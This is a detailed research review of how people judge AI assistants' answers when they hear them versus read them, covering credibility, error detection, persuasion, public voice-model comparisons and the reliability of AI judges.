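Overall, listeners in both experiments rated the answers about a quarter of a standard deviation more credible than readers did. This means the average listener found the answers more credible than about 60% of readers did. Neither group was very critical, since even readers rated the false answers above 5 out of 7.

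Most of the difference came from the false answers. Both groups rated false answers lower than true ones, but the gap was smaller among listeners. Gaiser and Utz estimated that it was smaller by 0.21 points in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.36) and 0.19 in the second (0.04 to 0.34). They estimated that listeners rated true answers only about 0.1 points higher than readers did, which could easily be due to chance.

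The first experiment's averages for true answers, 5.79 for both readers and listeners, are probably a small mistake. They do not fit the overall averages, which imply about 5.72 for readers and 5.84 for listeners. With those figures, listeners still penalised false answers less than readers did, but the difference is smaller than with the published averages.

False answers gained more credibility from being spoken than true ones did, which suggests that listeners examined the content less critically. If people simply trusted voices more, both should have gained about equally. Gaiser and Utz suggest that listening may take up more working memory than reading. Credibility ratings cannot show whether listeners missed the mistakes or noticed them and were more forgiving.

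Leaving out the source had a less consistent effect. In the first experiment, it lowered credibility among readers but not among listeners. In the second, it made almost no difference to readers either, and the overall test for a difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.17). In both experiments, listeners found an answer with no source about as credible as one from a reputable source. This matters because voice assistants often leave the source out. Gaiser and Utz cite a 2021 study of Alexa in which most answers were of unknown origin.

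IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) summarises Gaiser's later doctoral thesis on the subject. It suggests giving users interactive ways to verify a spoken answer, but these would help only people who choose to use them.

Gaiser and Utz predicted that people who cared more about a topic would be better at telling true answers from false ones. In the first experiment, however, the difference between ratings of true and false answers was larger among people who cared less. The order of the questions may explain this. Participants rated the relevance of the information after receiving the answer, so someone who noticed that an answer was wrong may have called it irrelevant for that reason.

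The device labels, smart speaker and search engine, make both experiments harder to interpret. Participants in the first experiment rated the smart speaker as more credible than the search engine (5.21 compared with 4.89). They gave these ratings after hearing or reading the answers, so this opinion could be either a cause or a result of their other ratings. The difference was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). People also expect one answer from a smart speaker but a list from a search engine, so a single written result may have seemed incomplete.

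Earlier research had mixed results. Gaiser and Utz describe a 2021 experiment with a messaging app in which people found video more credible than text, but audio and text did not differ significantly in credibility.

### Voice or conversation?

People may believe a smart speaker's answer more than an encyclopedia article because they hear it or because it resembles a reply in a conversation. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate these explanations. The researchers gave people in Britain the same information in one of three forms: a screenshot of a Wikipedia article, a video of ChatGPT typing a reply, or a video of Alexa speaking one. People should rate the typed reply like the article if only listening matters, and like the spoken reply if only conversation matters.

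Each topic had a true answer and an answer with two to four errors, and different people received each one. The comparison between true and false answers therefore did not depend on some topics being easier to believe. People could spot some of the errors without knowing the subject. For example, one answer recommended making loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed.

In the first experiment, 556 participants rated the credibility of answers on six topics. They rated Alexa's spoken answers highest, followed by ChatGPT's typed replies and then Wikipedia's articles. Credibility was 0.31 standard deviations higher for spoken replies than for typed ones. The difference between typed replies and articles was larger, even though both were read.

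The second experiment covered four of the topics and had 666 participants, about half of whom saw or heard versions without brand names. Participants again found the spoken answers more credible than the encyclopedia's, but not significantly more credible than the typed ones. The form of the answer explained about 11% of the variation in credibility in the first experiment and 3% in the second, after setting aside the other factors. Brand names made no detectable difference (p = 0.97).

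In both experiments, people were worse at telling true information from false when they heard it than when they read it in the encyclopedia. With typed replies, people in the first experiment did significantly better than with spoken ones and about as well as with the encyclopedia. In the second experiment, people did significantly worse with typed replies than with the encyclopedia and about the same as with spoken replies.

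The choice of topics may have contributed to this change. Anderl and colleagues dropped a question about the number of bones in the body because people who heard the answer or watched ChatGPT type it had rated the false version slightly above the true one. Dropping that question probably made both kinds of reply look less misleading. Still, they had planned the second experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. If speech really raised credibility by 0.31 over a typed reply, they would probably have found the effect again.

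They also asked participants about their experience. The table gives the average for the first experiment and then the second.

| Average rating | Spoken reply | Typed reply | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt like interacting with an intelligent being, out of 7 | 3.41; 3.26 | 3.72; 3.53 | 2.49; 2.56 |
| Easy to understand, out of 7 | 5.61; 5.45 | 5.95; 5.77 | 5.97; 5.90 |
| Enjoyable, out of 7 | 4.60; 4.32 | 4.96; 4.99 | 5.24; 4.53 |
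| Mental effort, out of 100 | 86.9; 77.5 | 85.1; 75.2 | 85.9; 72.8 |

Schroeder and Epley's research on job applicants suggests that a voice should make the source seem more intelligent than text does. Here, the typed reply gave at least as strong an impression of an intelligent being as the spoken one, so the impression seems to have come from the conversational form. Listeners also found the information harder to understand and less enjoyable than people who watched ChatGPT type it. People who held either opinion tended to rate the information as less credible, so these opinions cannot explain why the spoken answers were more credible in the first experiment. Listeners may have found them more credible because they could not look back at a suspicious statement, but the researchers did not test this directly.

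When Anderl and colleagues asked people which sources they generally trusted, online encyclopedias scored higher than both chatbots and voice assistants. Alexa's reputation therefore cannot explain why people found its answers more credible than Wikipedia's. This weakens the objection that reputation explains Gaiser and Utz's results, but the device label could still have mattered in their experiments, which compared a smart speaker with a search engine.

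Pace may also have affected how people judged the typed reply and the encyclopedia article, because they had to follow the reply as it appeared but could read the article at their own speed. Anderl and colleagues cite another study that found no difference in credibility between Wikipedia, ChatGPT and plain text when ChatGPT's conversational nature was less obvious. An experiment could separate the effects of pace and conversation by showing ChatGPT's whole reply at once.

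### Adding a voice to written text

Some assistants show an answer on screen while reading it aloud. Cohn and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 2,165 adults in the United States. Participants clicked to ask 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone saw the answers as text, and half also heard a female synthetic voice read them.

People who heard the answers rated them as more accurate than people who read them did. But they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were just as likely to say they would check an answer elsewhere. Hearing the voice did not change how risky they thought a wrong answer would be. Its effect on accuracy ratings was weaker than average for questions about medication and careers, and stronger for questions about health.

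*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from 1,485 of the same participants, so it does not independently confirm the earlier results. Participants aged 18 to 26 gave lower accuracy ratings than average, but the voice raised ratings by a similar amount in every generation.

The effect was small. The reported odds ratio is 1.12 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.22), but because of how the researchers coded the groups, it compares people who heard the voice with the midpoint between the two groups. The odds ratio between the groups themselves is about 1.25. For example, if 50% of people who only read an answer called it completely accurate, about 56% of those who also heard it would.

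All the answers were accurate, as far as the researchers knew, so the voice made people slightly more confident in true information. The experiment did not test whether it would also make them believe false information. It also did not test answers that people only hear. Listeners without a screen cannot reread an answer, which may matter more when the answer is false.

### Trust in live answers

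In most of these experiments, people judged prepared answers. In *Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 16 people instead used GPT-4 to look for health information and could ask follow-up questions. Each person used it through a chat page, an Amazon Echo Dot smart speaker and a home-made talking robot.

Participants trusted information from the chat page slightly more than information from the smart speaker, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.63). Only the difference between the chat page and the robot was significant (p = 0.024). With 16 people, an experiment like this can reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, roughly three times the effect that Gaiser and Utz found. The result is therefore compatible with speech being either somewhat more credible than text or somewhat less. The wording of the answers also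 varied because participants asked different questions.

In interviews afterwards, most participants said they trusted text the most. Some were used to reading about health on websites, and others liked being able to look back at earlier information. These comments do not necessarily conflict with the other experiments. Participants in Anderl and colleagues' research also said they trusted encyclopedias more than voice assistants, yet they rated specific statements as more credible when they heard Alexa say them. Asking users whether they trust spoken answers may therefore be a poor way to measure how readily they believe them.

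### Recommending a product

In Flavián, Akdim and Casaló's *Effects of voice assistant recommendations on consumer behavior*, participants got a recommendation for a suitcase or a restaurant, either from a written customer review or from a voice assistant's speech. In the first experiment, with 130 people, listeners found the recommendation more credible than readers did, though whether it was spoken or written explained only about 3% of the variation in credibility.

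Listeners were hardly more willing to buy the product than readers, with a correlation of only 0.02 between hearing the recommendation and intending to buy. The researchers still conclude that the extra credibility of the spoken recommendation made listeners more willing to buy. Their statistical model links hearing the recommendation to credibility, and credibility to the intention to buy. Either the extra credibility was too small to matter or something else about the voice offset its effect.

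The second experiment gave clearer evidence of persuasion. In it, 401 people chose between buying the product, looking at other options and keeping $85. The odds of buying were 1.6 times as high among listeners as among readers. Based on the statistical model's figures, about 42% of listeners and 31% of readers would buy the suitcase when the voice or reviewer was female.

These experiments changed the supposed author of the recommendation as well as whether people read or heard it. Readers thought it was a customer's opinion, and some may have suspected a fake review. Listeners thought it came from an assistant, even though the suitcase script began "Last week, I bought". A fairer test would have presented both versions as coming from the assistant.

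*Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) compared text and voice assistants in a preregistered experiment with 450 people. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people found the text assistant more human-like, which improved their opinion of the brand and increased their intention to buy. The voice took more mental effort to follow, which made people more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them. Participants who could see the earlier conversation on a screen while using the voice assistant still found it less human-like than the text assistant.

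Voice recommendations were also less persuasive than text ones in Voorveld and Araujo's *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*. The 180 participants considered scenarios with a smart speaker, a voice on a phone or text on a phone. They had the most concerns about security with the smart speaker, so it may affect people's reactions in ways that a voice on a phone does not.

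Voice quality may explain some of the conflict. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2024), 212 people used an assistant that recommended a camera. One version of the voice adjusted its rhythm, stress and intonation to what the user already knew, and it persuaded people more than text did, apparently because it seemed more human-like and more personal. Synthetic voices have also improved since some of the earlier experiments, so repeating those experiments might no longer show an advantage for text.

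### Changing opinions in conversation

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can change people's opinions in longer conversations. In the experiment, 616 people talked aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. One version argued for feminism, another argued against it, and a third pushed neither view. The first two versions moved opinions in the intended direction, with a larger shift in favour of feminism than against it. People who talked with the third version also became more favourable to feminism.

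That result shows that a spoken conversation with AI can change opinions, but not that speech is more persuasive than text, because nobody had the conversation in writing. Opinions also shifted with the third version, so the pro-feminist arguments may not have caused all of the change in the group that heard them.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that language models persuaded people more than a control conversation did, whether the models used text or speech. The speech group had only 24 people, too few for a useful comparison with text, and they could read a transcript as they talked.

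The largest experiments used only text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. AI systems persuaded people more than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did. Having to type may have put these experts at a disadvantage, since they normally speak. The AI's lead could therefore be smaller in spoken conversations, even if a voice made the AI more persuasive.

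### How large the effect of hearing is

The table puts the results for credibility, accuracy and trust on roughly the same scale. The figure for Cohn and colleagues is converted from the odds ratio of about 1.25, and the figure for Flavián and colleagues from a correlation of 0.17 between hearing a recommendation and finding it credible.

| Experiment | Speech compared with | What changed besides the modality | Advantage of speech, in standard deviations |
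|---|---|---|---|
| Gaiser and Utz, both experiments | Search engine result | Type of device | 0.26 and 0.25 |
| Anderl and colleagues, first experiment | ChatGPT typing a reply | Brand and device | 0.31 |
| Anderl and colleagues, second experiment | Chatbot typing a reply | Device, and brand for about half the participants | Not significant |
| Cohn and colleagues, 2024 data | Text alone | Nothing, but the text stayed on the screen | About 0.1 |
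| Flavián and colleagues, first experiment | Customer review | Supposed author | About 0.3 |
| Sun and colleagues | Chat page | Device and wording | Not significant, with only 16 people |

The most relevant comparison for a company deciding whether its chatbot should speak is between spoken and typed replies, because both are conversational. Anderl and colleagues found a difference of 0.31 standard deviations in one experiment and no significant difference in the other. The true effect is probably between zero and a third of a standard deviation, a range that includes Gaiser and Utz's estimates. The comparison between Alexa and Wikipedia produced a larger difference, but much of it came from presenting the information as a reply.

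Even a small average effect could matter if it comes mainly from false answers, as Gaiser and Utz's results suggest, because the average would then understate how much more people believe a mistake when they hear it. Cohn and colleagues used only true answers, which may be one reason they found a smaller effect.

An experiment in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* avoided the problem of different labels by having some people read the script of a conversation with Google Assistant and others listen to a recording of it. It tested how people chose a restaurant when some information was missing, but the same design could test credibility if the assistant gave both true and false answers.

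## How well people catch wrong answers by ear and by eye

Gaiser and Utz found that listeners lowered their credibility ratings for false answers less than readers did. But people lose nothing by rating a false answer as credible, and they can still decide not to act on it. Paying people for correct decisions is a stronger test because they then lose money if they accept a wrong answer.

González and colleagues ran such a test, released in 2020 and published in 2021 as *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* They hired 525 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker received an assistant's answers to 40 questions from real Google searches, such as how many seasons the television series *Marco Polo* had. Half the answers were wrong. Workers gained 15 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one and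 got nothing for rejecting an answer. They also received $10 in basic pay, and the final bonus could not be negative.

If a worker thinks an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected gain in dollars from accepting it is:

0.15p − 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15(2p − 1)

This is positive only when p is above one half, so workers should accept the answers they think are more likely right than wrong. Accepting everything or rejecting everything would give an accuracy of 50%. Workers could do better only by telling right answers from wrong ones, and trusting a voice more would not help them do that.

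### More evidence helped readers but not listeners

The researchers divided the workers into seven groups of 75. Five groups listened to the responses and two read them. The simplest version of the response gave only the answer. Another added the system's confidence, as in "I am 41 percent confident". The other versions gave the confidence and evidence from Wikipedia, which was the sentence containing the answer, the whole paragraph around it, or a one-sentence summary by the researchers. The table shows how often workers made the right decision.

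| What the assistant gave | Listeners | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.2% | – |
| Answer and confidence | 68.1% | – |
| Answer, confidence and summary | 71.3% | – |
| Answer, confidence and sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Answer, confidence and paragraph | 70.4% | 77.6% |

With one sentence of evidence, readers and listeners did about equally well. With a paragraph, readers did 7.2 points better than listeners (p < 0.01). Listeners did better with the sentence than with the paragraph (p < 0.01), which is good evidence that a longer explanation is worse for them. Readers did 2.9 points better with the paragraph, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

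González and colleagues compared pairs of groups but did not report a test of whether length affected listeners and readers differently. It probably did, because the change in accuracy from the sentence to the paragraph differed by 8.1 points between the two groups, and the reported p-values imply that this difference has a standard error of no more than about three points.

The *Marco Polo* answer suggests why. The evidence sentence, that Netflix cancelled the series after two seasons, is enough to answer the question, but the paragraph goes on to cover Netflix's financial loss, an actor's roles and the channel that first developed the series. Readers given paragraphs typically took 16 seconds per question, which is too fast for most people to read about 100 words and decide, so they probably skimmed. Listeners took 45 seconds, so their lower accuracy did not come from having less time.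 Voice quality is also an unlikely cause, since about 90% of listeners rated the voice's clarity as good or excellent.

Length may not be the only problem. The spoken summary lasted about 15 seconds, the same as the sentence, but it contained more information, and accuracy was 4.3 points lower with the summary (p < 0.01). González and colleagues attribute this to the extra load on working memory. However, nobody read the summaries, so they may have been worse evidence whether heard or read. The results supported neither version of the researchers' prediction, which was that accuracy would be higher with the summary than with confidence alone (in the preprint) or than with the sentence (in the published version).

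### The wrong answers people accepted

Workers who heard only an answer and the AI's stated confidence in it accepted 40% of the wrong answers. Adding a sentence of evidence reduced this to 34% when spoken and 32% when written, and a written paragraph reduced it to 30%. A spoken paragraph made no reliable difference to how many wrong answers listeners accepted, but it did help them recognise correct ones.

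Since half the answers were wrong, these figures also imply that, with the sentence, listeners accepted roughly 85% of correct answers and readers roughly 81%. Listeners may have been slightly more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, which would fit the research on credibility. But these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

About 30% of the questions each misled many workers. In 60–65% of the cases the researchers examined, the evidence made a wrong answer seem plausible without confirming it. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the assistant named Saint Anthony of Padua instead of Saint William of Perth. Its evidence described Anthony as a Portuguese priest and friar but did not mention adoption.

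In another 30–35% of cases, the evidence repeated words from the question. In one case, the assistant said that baseball's National League has 30 teams, citing a sentence that gave 30 as the total for two leagues, "with 15 teams in each league". Such mistakes may be harder to catch by ear, because listeners can't glance back at the start of the sentence. González and colleagues did not report how often each type of mistake misled listeners and readers.

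The assistant stated only 37% confidence in its answer about the saint. Workers who trusted that number should have rejected the answer, but many accepted it. Among workers who received the answer alone and gave usable feedback, about half wanted the voice to change with the system's certainty. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) tested a similar idea with people who listened for mistakes in transcripts of their own speech. Its results suggest that changing the audio according to the software's confidence can help people find errors. But noticing a wrong word in one's own sentence is easier than recognising a false fact, so the method may not work as well for an assistant's answers.

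### Helpful explanations and accurate decisions

Over 85% of readers thought the paragraph was the right length, but nearly 65% of listeners found it too long, González and colleagues report in the preprint. Yet at least 80% of every group that received more than the bare answer agreed that the responses had helped them decide, and agreement was only slightly higher for the written paragraph, at close to 90%. Helpfulness ratings would therefore not have shown that listeners made better decisions with the sentence than with the paragraph.

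One reason is that each worker experienced only one version, so they could not tell whether another would have helped more. An explanation can also seem helpful while leading someone to the wrong decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews research in which explanations made people more confident and made an AI system seem more useful, without necessarily improving decisions.

People's opinions of their own performance can be just as misleading. In *Hear Me Out* (Roy, Balayn and colleagues, 2023), 49 people judged how relevant passages were to search queries, and the researchers compared their judgements with those of trained assessors. Readers were right 68.4% of the time and listeners 65.9%, which was equivalent by the researchers' standard of 7.5 points. Yet listeners rated their own performance 5.7 out of 7 on average, and readers 4.2.

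Roy and colleagues also varied the length of the passages, which gives another test of whether longer material is worse for listeners.

| Words in passage | Average audio length | Readers correct | Listeners correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–32 | 10 seconds | 66.7% | 67.7% |
| 33–53 | 17 seconds | 74.5% | 64.1% |
| 54–74 | 25 seconds | 66.5% | 72.4% |
| 90–120 | 36 seconds | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| 121–151 | 55 seconds | 74.0% | 64.0% |

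The effect of length did not differ significantly between readers and listeners. Readers scored ten percentage points higher than listeners on the longest passages, but also on some of the short ones, and the two groups scored the same at 90–120 words. Each person judged only eight passages of each length, so the individual percentages are imprecise.

The difference in task may also explain why Roy and colleagues did not find the disadvantage that González and colleagues found with paragraphs of similar length. A listener can often tell that a passage is relevant from its general subject, but checking an answer takes more memory because the listener must compare a specific claim with specific evidence.

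### When the AI is always right

The results of an experiment at Delft University of Technology seem to favour listening. In *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) asked 375 people to rate the credibility of four online claims from 1 to 100. A rating counted as correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale. One group had no help, and the other five received an AI system's assessment as text, audio, charts, text with charts, or audio with charts.

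People were correct 34.1% of the time without help, 38.6% with charts, 47.2% with text and 55.6% with audio. Adding charts made little difference to text (49.6%) or audio (55.3%). Robbemond and colleagues do not report a direct test of the difference in accuracy between audio and text. A rough calculation from their figures gives p ≈ 0.07, or p ≈ 0.03 if the groups with added charts are included. Both values overstate the evidence because they treat one person's four ratings as independent.

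More importantly, the AI's assessments were always correct. They included the probability that the claim was true, so a participant could get every rating right by copying that number onto the scale. The experiment therefore measured how closely people followed good advice. If listeners follow advice more readily than readers, they will do better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time. With one version of its interface, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. People using the second version were no better at telling good advice from bad, but that version would have looked better if the AI had always been right.

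### Spoken answers from current chatbots

The system that González and colleagues used predates today's chatbots. It copied its evidence from Wikipedia, so the evidence was genuine even when the answer was wrong. A chatbot writes its own explanation and can invent evidence for a wrong answer, which may make the error harder to detect. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one to three of ten experts mentioned any given type of fabrication unprompted when they assessed answers to scholarly questions. One expert caught a false citation by chance, because it got the expert's own name wrong.

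Half the answers in the older experiment were wrong, which gave workers good reason to be suspicious. People who use a more reliable assistant may be less careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), even a consistently unhelpful model persuaded people 61% of the time when they had not been confident in their own answer. People who ask an assistant a factual question are usually unsure of the answer too.

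Anderl and colleagues ran experiments with answers more like a chatbot's. Their listeners were also worse than encyclopedia readers at telling true answers from false ones. Participants only gave ratings, with no money at stake.

However, Anderl and colleagues did record whether people checked the facts online. In the first experiment, 44 of the 600 people they recruited (7%) said they had, and there was no detectable difference between modalities (p = 0.47). The researchers excluded these people from the analysis, and González and colleagues forbade their workers to look anything up. Both experiments therefore leave out one of the main ways users catch mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many said they check what AI tells them, for example against other websites.

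González and colleagues point out that a test which allowed checking would have to count the time and effort it takes as a drawback. Checking probably takes listeners more of both. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can open another tab, but someone listening to a smart speaker has to find a screen, or ask another question and remember the original answer while waiting for the reply.

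## What public voice comparisons and AI judges can show

Broukhim and colleagues' comparison of readers' and listeners' preferences had only 94 raters and 100 prompts. Public comparisons of voice systems collect thousands of votes from people asking their own questions. An AI judge, which is a model that rates or compares responses in place of a person, can score as many answers as a developer can pay for. Neither can yet show on a larger scale how people's judgments differ between reading and listening, because none of the public comparisons below gives people the same answers as both text and speech, and AI judges assess the words of a response more reliably than its delivery.

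### Speaking a question and reading the answer

For *Mind the Gap* (2025), Li, Held and colleagues recruited 484 chatbot users and asked them to speak to AI systems about anything they would expect a voice assistant to handle. Two anonymous systems replied in text, and the user chose the better reply or called a tie. The researchers collected about 7,500 votes on six systems. Five took in audio directly. The sixth used Whisper to transcribe the speech and Llama 3, a small text model, to reply.

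The chain won, ahead of GPT-4o, which had come first on more of the standard tests of speech understanding than any other system. Most requests depended only on the words, so a system that could also hear the user's tone had little chance to benefit. In a sample of 100 recordings, half were requests for knowledge, such as "What is galaxy?"

Li and colleagues then checked whether 20 standard speech benchmarks predicted the votes. No single benchmark was a strong predictor, and together they explained only 30% of the variation in preference. Only two had a significant positive link with the votes. In one, models answer questions about spoken passages, which they can do from a transcript. In the other, they identify the speaker's age, and every system did worse than random guessing. With only six systems, a benchmark can easily correlate with the votes by chance.

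The ranking cannot show what listeners want, because users read the replies and never heard them. In 100 user explanations that the researchers read, the most common reason for a preference was the level of detail (31%), and users generally wanted more. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, readers also used the word "detail" more often than listeners did. A short reply that would suit a listener could therefore lose to a more detailed one when people read both. Li and colleagues think this probably hurt the ranking of GPT-4o, the only one of the six tuned to reply in speech.

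### Hearing both answers

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, launched a comparison in March 2026 that includes spoken replies. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu et al., 2026) describes two rankings based on votes from the company's chat platform. Users speak their prompts in both, then read two replies side by side in Dictate or hear two replies in the speech-to-speech version. The comparisons interrupt fewer than 5% of voice prompts, so people are judging replies to things they wanted to ask.

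Speech-to-speech users can also read a transcript of each reply, though, and they can vote after playing three seconds of each, which is about eight words at an ordinary speaking pace. Someone could read both replies and use the audio only to sample the voices. The votes suggest that some people do read, because formatting such as headings and bold type, which cannot be heard, still slightly improved a spoken reply's chances of winning. The effect of formatting was much larger in Dictate. Users preferred longer replies in both versions.

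Speech-to-speech users also slightly favoured the first reply, while raters in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment favoured the second. The three-second minimum may explain this, since people can hear all of the first reply and then only part of the second.

After a speech-to-speech vote, users say whether the losing model misheard them, gave an insufficient answer or sounded worse. This partly separates content from delivery, but the ranking does not use these reasons. Gu, Gosai and Siegel (2026), in an announcement also titled *Voice Showdown*, report that one model's best voice won 30 percentage points more often than its worst. The company matches the two voices by gender and replaces the voice the user is used to, but does not give competing models the same voice.

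Three models appear in both rankings. The table shows their March 2026 scores, with Qwen 3 Omni fixed at 1,000 in each column. The adjusted scores are meant to remove the effects of length and formatting.

| Model | Read | Heard | Read, adjusted | Heard, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 1,019 | 1,059 | 1,015 | 1,102 |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| GPT Realtime | 875 | 962 | 926 | 1,015 |

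The models rank in the same order whether people read or hear their replies. After adjustment, GPT Realtime is clearly behind Qwen among readers but level with it, within the margin of error, among listeners. This doesn't show that listeners like GPT Realtime's answers more than readers do, because the models write new replies to different questions for each version, and Qwen lost spoken comparisons mainly because of how it sounded. The replies themselves also differed between versions, with models in both rankings using the wrong language far more often in speech than in text.

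A third public comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena*, is only about delivery. Visitors play two text-to-speech samples and vote for the voice they prefer.

| Comparison | What people hear | What people read | Content and delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Nothing | Both replies | Content only |
| Voice Showdown, Dictate | Nothing | Both replies | Content only |
| Voice Showdown, speech-to-speech | At least three seconds of both replies | Transcripts of both | Separate in users' reasons, combined in the ranking |
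| Speech Arena | Two voice samples | Nothing they have to judge | Delivery only |

Scale AI could come close to a proper test by hiding the transcripts from some users and showing others only the transcripts of the same replies.

### AI scores compared with people's scores

Broukhim and colleagues also had AI models from three companies rate their 200 responses, ten times as text and ten times as audio. They compared each response's average AI score with its average human score in the same format.

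| AI judge | Correlation with listeners | Correlation with readers | Average error, audio | Average error, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.69 | 12.3 points | 14.3 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.71 | 0.48 | 13.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash | 0.72 | 0.63 | 12.3 | 18.5 |

For audio, all three AI judges scored responses 11 to 18 points higher than the people who had the original conversations did. Human listeners also gave higher scores than those people, but only by about 7 points. For text, GPT-4o scored responses about 10 points higher than the original users did, while the other two judges scored them only 3 or 4 points higher, which could be due to chance. If a judge or listener adds the same number of points to every response, the same response still wins.

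Every AI judge had a smaller error for audio than for text, which could mean that the models judge speech well or that the audio scores were closer together. If people and the AI both give most responses scores between 70 and 90, they cannot disagree by much. The AI's scores were closer together for audio. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps between AI scores, the smallest gap was 9 points for audio and 23 for text.

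Correlation is a better guide because it does not depend on how widely the scores are spread in points. GPT-4o's correlation was nearly the same for audio and text, so its smaller audio error probably comes from the narrower spread of the audio scores. Gemini's and Qwen's scores correlated more strongly with listeners' scores than with readers'. Listeners' average scores were also slightly more reliable, which makes them easier to predict, but this explains little of the difference. After correcting for reliability by dividing each correlation by the square root of the human scores' reliability, Gemini's correlation is 0.79 for audio and 0.55 for text.

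That still doesn't show that Gemini was responding to the sound. The answers differed in their words, and a judge could predict much of the listeners' opinion from the words alone. Comparing Gemini's text scores with the listeners' scores would test this directly. If the text scores matched the listeners' scores as well as Gemini's audio scores do, the sound would have added nothing to the match.

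The follow-up experiment, which tested other voices on 30 prompts, gives some reason for doubt. Gemini's ratings had a correlation with listeners' ratings of 0.72 for the original voice, but only 0.53 to 0.60 for the three others. Qwen's correlations were 0.66 for the original and 0.43 to 0.63 for the others. Both models overrated answers most in the second female voice, whose sound listeners liked much less. Unlike people, the models may not have marked answers down for poor sound, but 30 prompts are too few to be sure of any difference between voices.

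### Using AI scores to decide how many people to ask

AI scores might be useful even if they cannot replace listeners. When an AI judge gave two responses very different scores, people agreed more with each other about those responses. This held for all three AI judges in both modalities, but the link was modest, with rank correlations between 0.23 and 0.40. The likely reason is that both people and AI models notice when one answer is much better than another.

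Broukhim and colleagues used this to work out how many raters a pair needs. They divided the pairs into fifths by the size of the AI's gap, then drew human raters at random to see how soon they settled on the full group's winner. A single listener picked that winner 76% of the time in the fifth with the widest gaps and 52% of the time in the fifth with the narrowest. For a single reader, the figures were 78% and 49%. In the widest fifth, an average of 2.3 listeners or 2.0 readers were needed to reach a winner that further raters did not change. The other fifths needed an average of 3.3 to 4.0 listeners or about three readers.

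They therefore suggest asking two people when the AI's gap is more than 9 points for audio or 23 for text, and three people otherwise. Using two raters instead of three cuts the cost of a pair by a third, but only a fifth of the pairs qualify, so the total saving would be about 7%.

The rule also has weaker support than its exact cut-offs suggest. On the less clear audio pairs, three listeners were not enough on average. New raters would probably match the full group's winner less often, because the raters in this test helped choose it. The cut-offs depend on the AI judge, since Gemini and Qwen generally gave wider gaps than GPT-4o. A developer using another judge or voice would need to recalculate them.

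### Judges that follow the words

Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested in *AudioJudge* whether one general-purpose audio model could replace the many specialised programs that measure speech. They gave GPT-4o Audio pairs of clips and asked whether the pronunciations matched, whether the speaker was the same, which clip was faster and which sounded better. With a simple prompt, it was right 46% of the time on pronunciation and 47% on speed, no better than guessing. Two people who did the same tasks scored 70% and 78%. Joining the clips into one recording and adding four worked examples raised the model's accuracy to 67% on pronunciation but only 55% on speed.

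The same approach did much better at ranking whole systems. In one test, the researchers converted written chatbot answers to speech, and the judge's ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. However, the human voters had read the answers, and the researchers had instructed the judge to ignore the voice. The test shows that a judge can recover readers' preferences from audio, but not whether it can predict listeners' preferences.

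In a further check with about 7,800 pairs, GPT-4o Audio matched 57% of the readers' votes when it received text and 56% when it received audio. Guessing among A, B and a tie would match 33%. It ranked the chatbots almost perfectly either way because mistakes on single pairs largely cancel out over thousands of votes. A judge whose decisions barely change between text and audio is useful for checking the content of spoken answers, but if people prefer different answers when they listen, it could miss the change completely.

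In another test, four people from the researchers' own circle listened to thirteen systems respond to spoken requests, such as telling a bedtime story in a whisper, and made 508 comparisons. The best AI judge setup combined separate judgements of wording, delivery and sound quality, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the human one. However, the systems' win rates in the human comparisons ranged from 12% to 80%, which made them much easier to tell apart than two versions of the same assistant would be.

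The AI judges also had biases. When people had called two answers a tie, GPT-4o Audio chose the longer one 49% of the time and the shorter one 38%. When it compared the speaking speeds of two clips, it said the second was faster for 49% of the pairs, whichever order they were played in.

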